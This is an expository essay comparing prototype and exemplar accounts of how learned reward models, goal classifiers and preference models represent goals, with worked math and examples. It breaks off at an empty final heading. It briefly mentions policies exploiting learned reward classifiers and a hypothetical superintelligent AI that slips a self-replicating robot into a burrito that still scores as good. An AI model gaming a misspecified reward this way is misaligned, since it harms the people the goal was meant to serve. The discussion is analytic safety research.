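# Do reward models learned from examples represent goals as prototypes or exemplars?

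## What does it mean to represent a goal as a prototype or as exemplars?

A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or responses. Developers use the scores to train an AI system, by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, or to choose among several candidate outputs. They usually learn the function from examples because nobody can write the goal down precisely. An engineer who wants a robot to tidy a table has no definition of "tidy" in camera pixels, and a company that wants helpful answers from a chatbot has no formula for helpfulness. People can still recognise success, so they supply examples, and developers fit a neural network to those examples.

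A reward model has to score outcomes that weren't among its training examples, and those scores depend on how it represents the examples. Psychologists have long disagreed about how people represent categories. Some hold that a person who learns a category forms a summary of it, called a prototype, and judges new cases by how close they are to the summary. Others hold that the person remembers individual members, called exemplars, and compares new cases with those. A goal is also a category, made up of the outcomes that count as success, and a reward model can score the same outcome very differently depending on whether it represents the goal as a prototype or as exemplars.

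### Goal classifiers and preference models

A goal classifier is a reward model that outputs the probability that a state counts as success. Its positive examples are successful end states, such as photographs of an object in the right place. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) developed a well-known version, VICE, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. VICE needs only examples of the result, whereas earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, needed full demonstrations of the task.

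Training runs in a loop. The policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, acts for a while. Logistic regression then fits a classifier to separate the human's success examples from what the policy has just done, and the policy changes to make success more probable according to the classifier. Fu and colleagues had in mind a weakness of simpler classifiers. If an engineer trains a classifier to separate desired from undesired states and uses it as the reward, it is unclear which undesired states to include, and the policy can learn to exploit the classifier much as it would exploit a badly written reward.

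Preference models start from comparisons instead. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and marks one as better, which makes a preference pair: a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The network gives each response a score $r$, and the Bradley-Terry model (after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952) turns the difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,y^+) - r(q,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

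Here $q$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,y^+) - r(q,y^-)\big)$$

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged. A preference model therefore has no built-in score at which a response becomes a success, whereas a goal classifier has a natural threshold at a probability of 0.5.

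An ordinary network of either kind turns its input into features, which are numbers that represent the input, and a final layer called the reward head usually takes a weighted sum of them. The network contains no explicit list or average of past successes, so asking whether it represents its goal as a prototype or as exemplars means asking which of two scoring rules from psychology its scores or its features resemble.

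### The dispute over human categories

The oldest view defines a category by a set of features that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. Every member is then an equally good example. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, recount how this view lost support. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her associates argued that most everyday categories have no fixed boundary and no single set of critical features. They also argued that members differ in typicality, or how well they represent the category. For example, a cow is a more typical mammal than a whale. People are also quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category than an atypical one.

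In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele had already proposed that people learn a category by forming an impression of its central tendency. They taught people to sort patterns of dots, each a distortion of an original that the learners had not seen. According to Medin and Schaffer, two results from this line of research seemed to strongly support prototypes. People classified the unseen original almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had studied, and better than other new patterns. After a delay of several days, they had also forgotten more about the studied patterns than about the original. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) traces the corresponding decision rule, which assigns a new item to the category with the closest prototype, to Stephen Reed's 1972 work.

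Medin and Schaffer thought that stored examples might explain all of this without any summary of the category. In their theory, a new item calls up stored items that resemble it, and the labels of those items determine how it is classified. Similarity on each dimension is a number between 0 and 1, and overall similarity is the product of those numbers, so one large difference can make overall similarity low even when the items match on every other dimension. Their example is a mannequin, which looks like a person in most respects but which people don't classify as one.

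Multiplying mismatches also means that an item can score higher by closely matching one stored member than by moderately matching all of them. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1. An item that differs in one dimension from one stored member and in three dimensions from another gets $s + s^3$, while an item that differs in two dimensions from both gets $2s^2$. The first total is always larger, by $s(1-s)^2$. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, the exemplar theory fitted people's classifications better than theories that add up evidence from separate features, a class that includes prototype theories.

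Robert Nosofsky extended the scheme in 1986 to dimensions that vary continuously. The two accounts now have a common mathematical form, which Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, set out side by side. Similarity to a prototype $p$ is

$$S_{\text{proto}}(x) = \exp\Big[-c \sum_i w_i\,|x_i - p_i|\Big]$$

and similarity to the stored members $m$ of category $A$ is

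$$S_{\text{ex}}(x) = \sum_{m \in A} \exp\Big[-c \sum_i w_i\,|x_i - m_i|\Big]$$

In both formulas, $x_i$ is the new item's value on feature $i$, $w_i$ is the attention that feature receives, and $c$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The prototype is usually the average of the members' features. The only difference between the formulas is that the prototype model averages the members and then measures one distance, while the exemplar model measures the distance to every member and then adds up the similarities. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, similarity is still a product over features, as in Medin and Schaffer's model.

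To choose between two categories, both models divide:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{S_A(x)}{S_A(x) + S_B(x)}$$

The psychologists' rule has the same algebra as the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of similarity as the score. However, the rule compares one item's similarity to two categories, while a preference model compares two responses by one standard.

An exemplar model can rank items differently depending on whether it scores them by total or relative similarity. Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* proposed that people classify an item by its relative similarity but recognise it as familiar by its summed similarity to everything stored. The paper tested this on older data from learners who had sorted descriptions of people into two clubs by age, education and marital status. One description was the perfect Club 1 type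 but never appeared in training, while another was a less perfect Club 1 member that appeared often. Learners were more confident that the perfect type belonged to Club 1, but more confident that they had seen the frequent one before. With one adjustable parameter, the exemplar model reproduced both orderings. It gave the frequent description a summed similarity of 14.9 and a Club 1 probability of 0.78, compared with 5.5 and 0.87 for the perfect type. A full description of an exemplar-based scoring rule therefore has to specify whether the score is a total or a ratio.

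Researchers have not settled whether people represent categories as prototypes or exemplars, and Bowman and colleagues cite meta-analyses on both sides. They scanned 29 people who were learning two species of cartoon animal. In tests during the learning phase, activity followed the prototype formula in some brain regions and the exemplar formula in others. By the final test only the prototype signal remained, and the prototype model fitted the answers of 66% of participants better than the exemplar model. Perhaps people can use either, depending on the task and how much they have learned.

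### A box on a shelf

Suppose a robot has to put a box on a shelf, and its reward model is learned from four placements that people approved, at 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm from a mark. Position is the only feature, and similarity is $\exp(-\text{distance in cm})$. The prototype is the average of the four placements, 5 cm.

| Position of the box | Prototype at 5 cm | Sum over four exemplars | Sum over two clusters, at 0.5 and 9.5 cm |
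|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.007 | 1.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 cm | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 5 cm | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 11 cm | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 14 cm | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

(The columns are on different scales, so the comparisons to make are those within a column.)

The prototype model gives its highest score to 5 cm, where nobody has approved a box, and a robot trained on it would learn to put boxes there. The exemplar model gives 5 cm less than a twentieth of the score it gives 0 cm. If we put the logarithms of these similarity scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of preferring 0 cm to 5 cm is 0.7% under the prototype model and 96% under the exemplar model. The four data points don't show which model is right. The people who approved the placements may have been keeping the middle clear for a lamp, in which case the prototype model rewards the placement they wanted to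 avoid. It is also possible that they would have liked the middle best but the robot never happened to try it, in which case the exemplar model is wrong to score it so low.

The approved placements themselves differ from their average, and a one-off placement differs more. If a fifth approved placement is added at 20 cm, the prototype moves to 8 cm and gives the box at 20 cm a score of about 0.000006, while the exemplar model gives it 1.0. Averaging reduces the influence of a one-off approval, whether it was a mistake or a rare success. The exemplar model's high score is useful if the placement was an odd but valid solution, but if an annotator pressed the wrong button, the model rewards the mistake almost as highly as a real success.

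A box at 14 cm lies outside the range of the training examples. The exemplar model scores it half as high as a box in the middle of the shelf, while the prototype model scores it about 1/8,000 as high. The results change when the models also use failures. Suppose people have rejected placements at 4, 5 and 6 cm, and the score is now the probability of success from the ratio rule. The rejected placements also average 5 cm, so the two prototypes coincide and the prototype model returns 0.5 for every position on the shelf. The exemplar model separates the successes from the failures well, with a probability of 0.98 at 0 cm and 0.03 at 5 cm. But it also returns 0.98 at 14 cm, and would do so at 40 cm. Beyond 10 cm, moving the box further right reduces its similarity to every stored success and failure by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Summed similarity falls as outcomes become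 less like the training examples, but a goal classifier's output depends on relative similarity, so it can stay fully confident.

Whether a model accepts a borderline case depends on the cut-off score. With a cut-off at half its highest score, the prototype model accepts the box anywhere between 4.3 and 5.7 cm, which excludes all four approved placements. Lowering the cut-off until those placements just pass makes the model accept the box everywhere from 0 to 10 cm. With a cut-off at half its own highest score, the exemplar model accepts two separate strips, each reaching about 0.7 cm beyond the approved placements on either side.

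All of this assumes that similarity drops quickly with distance. With $c = 0.1$ instead of 1, the exemplar sum is 2.68 at 0 cm and 2.55 at 5 cm, and the dip in the middle nearly vanishes. When similarity drops slowly, remembered examples lead to judgements much like those from a prototype, which is one reason judgements alone may not reveal which representation produced them.

A goal can also be represented by clusters, a rule or an ideal. Clusters, in the last column, give a category several local prototypes. A rule states a test, such as "within 1 cm of 0 or 10". An ideal is the feature value that would serve the goal best, which may be an extreme rather than the average. For this shelf, it might be "as far from the lamp as possible". Zhang and colleagues place clusters on a statistical scale between prototypes and exemplars. A prototype corresponds to fitting one distribution of fixed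 shape, such as a bell curve described by its mean. Exemplars correspond to kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump on every data point. Mixture models, which have a handful of bumps, lie in between. On this view, a reward model can also fall between prototypes and exemplars.

### Concept-learning research and AI goals

Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, applied this psychology to AI goals in a 2015 workshop paper. In the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper*, Sotala wrote that AI systems may have to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being and rights, which have no formal definition. Evidence suggests that the human brain generates its concepts using a fairly limited set of rules. If so, a system built on similar rules might arrive at similar concepts. Sotala also listed obstacles, including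 that human concepts depend on having a body and on social life.

In the discussion under the forum post *My new paper*, Sotala distinguished defining a concept by necessary and sufficient criteria from specifying it, for instance by building a system that can learn it. A reader compared this to teaching somebody about the moon by describing it exactly or by pointing at it. Reward models are taught in the second way, through examples.

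Pointing goes wrong when the two parties use different concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows what a bike lane is might infer that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. The paper's experiment used simple grid mazes with a preferred goal, a less preferred goal, and shortcuts through the obstacles that some simulated walkers did not notice. In two of the three mazes, a walker who missed the shortcuts could not reach the preferred goal and settled for the other one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning confidently but wrongly inferred that the walker preferred the second goal. A version that inferred both the walker's understanding of the maze and the walker's preferences got the answer right from the same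 three paths. The 100 participants who watched replays of the paths also got it right, and took into account what the walker had noticed.

*Concept Alignment*, a later essay by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), argues that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. One of its examples is an image classifier that had learned to associate the word "wolf" with the snow in the background of wolf photographs. A reward model could also learn the wrong features, whether it represents a goal as a prototype or as exemplars. In the wolf example, a classifier that averaged the snowy pictures and one that stored each of them would both fail to recognize a wolf in a green field.

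The forum post *Communicating concepts in value learning* comes closer to addressing the choice between prototypes and exemplars. It observes that many proposals for teaching values to machines fit a parametric model, a fixed template with numbers adjusted to match the data. The argument for keeping the examples instead is that a learner's understanding of the world will change, and the learner can reinterpret stored examples in the new terms. In the shelf example, if the robot later becomes able to perceive tilt, photographs of the four approved boxes still show whether they stood upright, while a stored average of 5 cm does not.

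A commenter was unconvinced and described an AI with superhuman engineering skill that has to make a burrito, guided by millions of examples of good burritos and millions of bad burritos and other objects. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside would still be closer to the good examples than to the bad ones, because no example on either side contains such a robot and the burrito otherwise matches a good one. The objection applies equally to prototypes and exemplars. Multiplicative similarity of the kind Medin and Schaffer proposed could in principle rule the burrito out, as it does the mannequin, but only if the learner encodes the decisive dimension and gives it weight, and nothing in the training set would lead it to do so. The post's author granted that storing examples does not by itself make burritos safe, and would trust a learner more if it had also observed what happens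 to people who eat burritos.

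## Which kind of representation do the training methods favour?

Developers rarely decide whether a reward model should represent its goal as a prototype or as exemplars. But the type of data, loss function and length of training they choose can move the representation towards an average of the examples or towards a few individual ones.

### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning offers the clearest case of averaging. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had in mind tasks such as highway driving, where people can show good driving but can't say exactly how they trade a safe following distance against a reasonable speed. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The value of a policy then depends only on its feature expectations, the discounted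 total of each feature that it accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later states count for less. To estimate the expert's feature expectations, the algorithm totals the features along each demonstration and averages the totals. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its value is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length 1 or less. A learner can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without knowing the expert's weights.

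The algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin and using reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above $\epsilon$. The demonstrations affect the procedure only through their average, so any two sets of demonstrations with the same average lead to the same result.

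Matching average features can go badly wrong. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a pillar in the middle. Half the demonstrators pass it on the left and half on the right, and the only feature is sideways position, which is 0 on the left path and 1 on the right path. Ignoring discounting, the demonstrations average 0.5, and so does a path straight into the pillar. That path therefore matches the demonstrations perfectly, and the algorithm stops there if it happens to try it. A policy that flips a coin at the start and then goes left or right matches equally well, but feature matching doesn't favour it over the collision. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a later method explained in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), chooses the most random policy that matches. If the robot can go left, middle or right, that policy takes each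 path a third of the time, so it still hits the pillar in one run out of three.

No weight on sideways position can solve the problem, because a linear reward always scores the middle halfway between the two sides, never below both. Under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, the learner can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows with the part of the reward that the features leave out, which in this room is the collision.

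Richer features help, such as one for each path that equals 1 if the robot takes that path and 0 otherwise. The demonstrations then average $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ for left, middle and right, while the middle path, which runs into the pillar, gives $(0, 1, 0)$. The first round of the algorithm finds weights that reward both sides and penalise the middle. The following rounds find the left path and then the right one, and an even mixture of the two matches the demonstrations exactly. Abbeel and Ng used features of this kind in their grid experiments, where they divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 regions and gave each region its own feature.

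With one feature per possible outcome, the average is just a record of how often each outcome occurred, which is close to storing the examples. This holds more generally. If the dot product of two feature vectors measures how similar two outcomes are, then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\Big) \cdot \phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$$

Similarity to a prototype in feature space equals an exemplar model's summed similarity divided by the number of examples. A reward model can therefore average the features of its examples and still treat outcomes as an exemplar model would, if the features are rich enough to distinguish the examples.

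The drawback of using more features is that learning needs more data. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the sufficient number of demonstrations grows with the number of features $k$ as $k \log(2k/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a 5% chance of failure, going from one feature to 64 multiplies this number by about 136.

Developers can also let a network learn the features. The forum post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that the "reward function" in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is really a classifier, trained in each round to tell the expert from every policy found so far. Their classifier is linear in features that somebody chose beforehand. A neural network in the same role can learn that the expert appears on both sides of the pillar and never in the middle, and once the robot tries the middle path, the network has an example to which it can give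 a low score. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces this line of work from grid worlds seen as pixels to simulated robots with continuous movement. VICE, the method of Fu and colleagues, applies the same idea to end states. Once a network learns the features, what the reward model represents depends on how the classifier arranges its examples, and is no longer determined by the assumption that only an average matters.

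### Success classifiers

There is good evidence that training pulls ordinary classifiers towards prototypes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers from three families of network on seven standard datasets. They trained for 300 to 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer features of images from each class converged on the class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them, and the weight vectors of the final layer lined up with the means. The classifier ended up choosing the class with the nearest mean, which is Reed's prototype rule from 1972. Papyan and colleagues named the whole pattern neural collapse.

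The prototype here is an average of learned features, which can be very different from an average of outcomes. Take the shelf from the previous section, with approved placements at 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm and rejected ones at 4, 5 and 6 cm. A fully collapsed classifier would map the four approved placements to one point in its feature space and the three rejected ones to another. It would classify by the nearest mean in that space, so it would reject a box at 5 cm even though 5 cm is the average of the approved positions. It would also give all four approved placements the same score, whereas a human prototype makes some members more typical than others.

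Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list the conditions under which researchers normally expect the pattern:

- The number of classes is at most one more than the number of features.
- Every class has the same number of examples.
- The labels are free of noise, so that near-identical inputs never carry different labels.
- Training continues past zero error, towards zero loss.

A goal classifier has two classes, so it easily meets the first condition, but the others are harder to meet. There are usually far more ways to fail than to succeed, so a log of a robot's attempts will mostly contain failures, although an engineer can sample equal numbers of each. In a method like VICE, the "failure" examples are the states the policy has just visited. These change throughout training, so the classifier never gets hundreds of passes over a fixed dataset. Once the policy starts to succeed,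 some of its states look just like the human's success examples but are labelled as failures. Wu and Papyan cite work suggesting that memorising noisy labels degrades the collapse.

The diversity of failures is a weaker objection than it may seem, because a flexible network can bring very different images together if training rewards it for doing so. Failures have no obvious centre in pixel space, but neither do many of the categories in ImageNet, one of the datasets on which Papyan and colleagues found collapse. Diversity does mean that a new kind of failure may land far from the failure mean, since nothing in training brought it there.

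In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that even standard classifiers rarely collapse fully under ordinary training, because the network can reduce its loss by making its features longer without improving the angles between them. Their networks came within about 5% of full collapse only after they constrained features and weights to a sphere and changed the loss. Wu and Papyan, however, found partial collapse where all four conditions fail. They trained small language models on children's stories, treating each of 29,233 possible next tokens as a class. Features gathered more tightly around their class means as the models grew and trained for longer, though the final layer's weights did not line up with the means. It seems fair to treat collapse as a tendency of classification that goal classifiers share to some degree, and to expect some examples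 to fall outside the clusters.

Pairwise training gives less reason to expect good answers to converge on a single point, because "chosen" and "rejected" are not classes. When an annotator ranks three answers, the middle one is rejected in one pair and chosen in another. The rejected answer to an easy question may also be better than the chosen answer to a hard one. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so anything they share, such as their topic, cancels out. The loss therefore gives the network no reason to bring good answers about cooking and good answers about law to the same point.

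(There is an idealised exception. If every response appeared in only one pair, and training could move its features anywhere with a penalty on their length, the cheapest arrangement would put all the chosen responses at one point and all the rejected ones at the opposite point.)

Developers also tend to stop training preference models early. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF*, trained theirs for at most five passes through the data, far fewer than 350, and stopped sooner if the results stopped improving. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots with a preference model.)

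### Preference models and hard pairs

For preference models, the reward head gives a more exact answer. Suppose the features are fixed and the head scores a response $y$ as $w \cdot \phi(y)$. For each preference pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, and so minimise

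$$L(w) = \sum_i -\log \sigma(w \cdot d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. Because the derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, this means

$$-\sum_i \sigma(-w\cdot d_i)\, d_i + \lambda w = 0$$

or, after rearranging,

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i p_i\, d_i, \qquad p_i = \sigma(-w\cdot d_i)$$

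The number $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the wrong order of pair $i$. The reward head is therefore a sum of the training comparisons, each weighted in proportion to how badly the model still fits it. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a robot reward model with a pairwise logistic loss, similarly describes the loss as concentrating on pairs that are ambiguous or in the wrong order.

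When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty keeps $w$ close to zero. Every $p_i$ is then about one half, so all the comparisons count equally and $w$ points along the mean difference, the average chosen response minus the average rejected one. When $\lambda$ is very small and some set of weights can rank every pair correctly, $w$ becomes large and each $p_i$ is roughly $\exp(-w\cdot d_i)$. If the chosen response in one pair leads by 5 points more than in another, the first pair has less than 1% of the second's influence. The few pairs that are hardest to rank therefore largely determine $w$, and its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which maximises the smallest lead in the training set for weights of a given length.

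A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the two features measure how detailed and how accurate an answer is. In nine preference pairs, the chosen answer is two units more detailed and equally accurate, so $d = (2, 0)$. In a tenth, it is one unit less detailed but one unit more accurate, so $d = (-1, 1)$. The mean difference is $(1.7, 0.1)$. It ranks the first nine pairs correctly but the tenth wrongly, giving the chosen answer a lead of $-1.7 + 0.1 = -1.6$. The maximum-margin direction, $(0.5, 1.5)$, gives the chosen answer a lead of 1 in all ten pairs.

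Now compare two new answers, one of which is a unit more detailed and half a unit less accurate than the other, a difference of $(1, -0.5)$. The mean difference favours the more detailed answer by 1.65 points. The maximum-margin direction favours the more accurate one by 0.25. Solving the equation for $w$ at several strengths of the penalty shows the change from one to the other:

| $\lambda$ | Weights $w$ | Influence $p$ of the odd pair, relative to one ordinary pair | Lead of the chosen answer in the odd pair | Lead of the more detailed new answer |
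|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.46, 0.06) | 2.1 | −0.40 | 0.43 |
| 1 | (1.12, 0.62) | 6.4 | −0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | (1.82, 2.78) | 10.9 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | (2.69, 5.53) | 12.1 | 2.84 | −0.07 |
| 0.001 | (3.65, 8.42) | 12.6 | 4.77 | −0.56 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the model ranks all ten training pairs correctly and ranks the more detailed new answer higher. This second ranking changes only around $\lambda = 0.01, after accuracy on the training pairs has stopped changing. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the odd pair has 13.5 times the influence of an ordinary pair.

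The odd pair may be a valid exception or an annotator's mistake. If it is valid, averaging it with the other pairs loses the only evidence in the data that accuracy matters.

Graf, Bousquet and colleagues (2009) proved a related result for ordinary classifiers, which suggests that prototypes and hard cases are two ends of one family of methods. They showed that the classifier that assigns each case to the nearest class mean is a limit of any soft-margin classifier (one that tolerates some errors in exchange for a wider margin). Boosting that prototype classifier (training it repeatedly with more weight on the cases it gets wrong) yields the support vector machine, the standard maximum-margin method.

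The length of training has much the same effect as the penalty. If $w$ starts at zero, every $p_i$ starts at one half, so the first step of gradient descent over the whole dataset moves $w$ exactly along the mean difference. Only later, as the model gets the easy pairs right, do the hard ones take over. A preference model that sees its data only a few times should therefore stay nearer the averaging end, at least in its reward head. That is a guess about typical practice, however. Developers usually train the layers below the head as well, and those layers can change the features of individual pairs. With more features than training pairs, it is also usually possible to find weights that rank every pair correctly, including the mislabelled ones. (How much reward models actually memorise is the subject of a later section.)

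Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved a version of the equation for $w$ that applies to deep networks in general. If training reaches any point where the derivative is zero, and developers put an L2 penalty on the last layer, the network's output before its final squashing function is a sum over training examples:

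$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the slope of the loss at example $i$. For a preference model, each term is a stored comparison, and $\alpha_i$ is the $p_i$ above up to a constant. The formula looks much like the exemplar formula from psychology, except that similarity is a dot product instead of an exponential of distance, and stored examples can lower the output for a new case (inhibitory examples) as well as raise it (excitatory examples).

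Yeh and colleagues used the decomposition to explain mistakes. One network labelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that most inhibited the label "antelope" showed antelopes alongside other animals, and were labelled as the other animal. In another test, they flipped the labels of 40% of the training images in a set of cars and horses, then checked images in order of the size of $\alpha_i$. This found as many mislabelled images as influence functions did, an established method that takes more computation. The result fits the example of the odd pair, in that the comparisons with the most effect on a trained model include the mistakes.

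A linear last layer doesn't by itself make a network an exemplar model. With dot products, the sum over examples equals a single dot product with $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi(x_i)$. That vector is enough to compute every score, so the developers can delete the training data without changing any of them. An exponential similarity function doesn't allow this simplification, which is why the prototype and exemplar formulas in psychology make different predictions. For a linear last layer, the difference between a prototype and an exemplar model is how evenly the influence is spread over the examples.

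$\alpha_i$ also does not measure what would happen if an example were missing. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) classes representer points as estimators that only approximate an example's true influence, and notes that a group's effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' effects. In the example above, removing one of the nine ordinary pairs leaves the maximum-margin direction unchanged, because eight identical pairs remain. Removing all nine changes the direction to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which penalises detail.

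### Scores without a peak

So far the mean difference has stood in for a prototype. But the psychologists' prototype formula peaks at the prototype, and a linear score has no highest point. If the average chosen answer is more detailed than the average rejected one, then an answer more detailed than any in the training data scores higher still. (A later section deals with what happens far outside the training data.) The nearest-mean rule of a collapsed classifier behaves the same way. The squared distance from $x$ to the failure mean $\mu_F$, minus the squared distance to the success mean $\mu_S$, is

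$$\|x-\mu_F\|^2 - \|x-\mu_S\|^2 = 2\,(\mu_S - \mu_F)\cdot x + \text{constant}$$

which keeps growing as $x$ moves past the success mean and away from failure. The model has two prototypes, but its best possible case is at neither of them.

People's concepts of goals have a similar structure. Lawrence Barsalou's 1985 paper *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories* compared taxonomic categories, such as vegetables, with categories people form to achieve a goal, such as clothes to wear in the snow. It tested three predictors of how typical a member seems: its average similarity to the other members (central tendency), its closeness to an ideal that serves the goal, and how often it comes up as a member of the category (frequency). Central tendency was the strongest predictor in taxonomic categories. In goal-derived categories,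 ideals and frequency each correlated independently with typicality, but central tendency did not. The ideal food to eat on a diet, for example, has zero calories, although very few of the foods dieters eat have none. Ideals also mattered in taxonomic categories, where more nutritious vegetables seemed more typical.

A reward model's category is almost by definition goal-derived, so these findings are relevant to the people who label its data. If annotators judge responses by closeness to an ideal, a model that scores along a direction may fit their choices better than one with a peak at the average approved response. But a direction is only partly like an ideal, since improvement stops at an ideal such as zero calories, while a linear score has no such point. An ideal also comes from understanding what the goal is for, whereas $w$ comes from whatever distinguished the chosen responses in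 the data. Whether frequency affects $w$ depends on how it is computed, since repeating a pair nine times gives it more weight in the mean difference but doesn't change the maximum-margin direction.

### Designs with prototypes or ideal points

Some researchers don't leave the matter to training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a preference model called Proto-RM that contains explicit prototypes, some for chosen responses and some for rejected ones. Each prototype starts as the average of the features of two examples. If a response lies too far from all the existing prototypes, the model creates a new one. It then replaces the response's own features with a weighted average of prototypes, in which nearer prototypes count for more:

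$$\phi'(y) = \sum_k P_k\, c_k, \qquad P_k \propto \exp\big(-\text{distance}(\phi(y), c_k)\big)$$

where $c_k$ is prototype $k$ and the weights $P_k$ add up to 1. During training, the average covers only prototypes with the response's own label. A linear layer scores the result, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains the whole system, along with a term that controls how far apart the prototypes are.

Since $\phi'(y)$ is an average of prototypes, its score is an average of the prototypes' scores, and no response can score higher than the best prototype. Proto-RM therefore lacks the open-ended direction of an ordinary linear head, along which the score can keep rising. The number of prototypes grows with the variety of the data, so Proto-RM belongs with the cluster models.

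Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared Proto-RM with an ordinary preference model on three datasets, using 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data. Proto-RM was more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On a dataset of human judgements of summaries, it chose the same summary as the annotators 67.7% of the time with 5% of the data, compared with 65.4% for the ordinary model. With 20% of the data, it roughly matched the ordinary model trained on all of it. This small advantage suggests that averaging over similar examples helps when data are scarce, as one would expect if individual comparisons are noisy. It is not evidence that ordinary preference models form prototypes, because building prototypes in should have made little difference if the models already formed them fully.

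An ideal-point model puts the peak wherever the comparisons suggest. Clyde Coombs proposed this kind of model in 1950, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, adapted it to reward models. A response scores higher the closer its features are to an ideal point $a$:

$$r(y) = -\|\phi(y) - a\|^2 = 2\,a\cdot\phi(y) - \|\phi(y)\|^2 - \|a\|^2$$

With the logistic function, an ideal-point model is a Bradley-Terry model with a different score, and it can express preferences that a linear score can't. Suppose a reader likes summaries of 100 words and finds both 50 and 200 words worse. If length is the only feature, a linear model must score the 100-word summary between the other two, while a model with an ideal point at 100 ranks it above both. The learned point is more like one of Barsalou's ideals than like a prototype, because it doesn't have to be the average of the chosen responses or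 even close to any response in the data.

The two designs coincide when all feature vectors have the same length, because $\|\phi(y)\|^2$ in the expanded formula is then constant and the ideal-point score is a linear score with $w = 2a$. Many language models rescale their last-layer features to a roughly constant length. In these models, a linear head has a highest-scoring point in the direction of $w$, though still not at the average chosen response.

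PAL gives each user a separate ideal point, a weighted average of a few "prototypical" points that all users share. These prototypes summarise kinds of people, not kinds of responses. A second version, PAL-B, replaces the ideal point with a preferred direction that depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B on summaries of Reddit posts, with labels arranged so that a majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, learned one ranking for everybody. This ranking averaged the two opposed groups, described neither, and predicted 58.9% of choices correctly. PAL-B with two prototypes predicted 92.8% correctly, and 91.6% for new users after seeing ten comparisons from each.

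## Can a model's judgements show which representation it uses?

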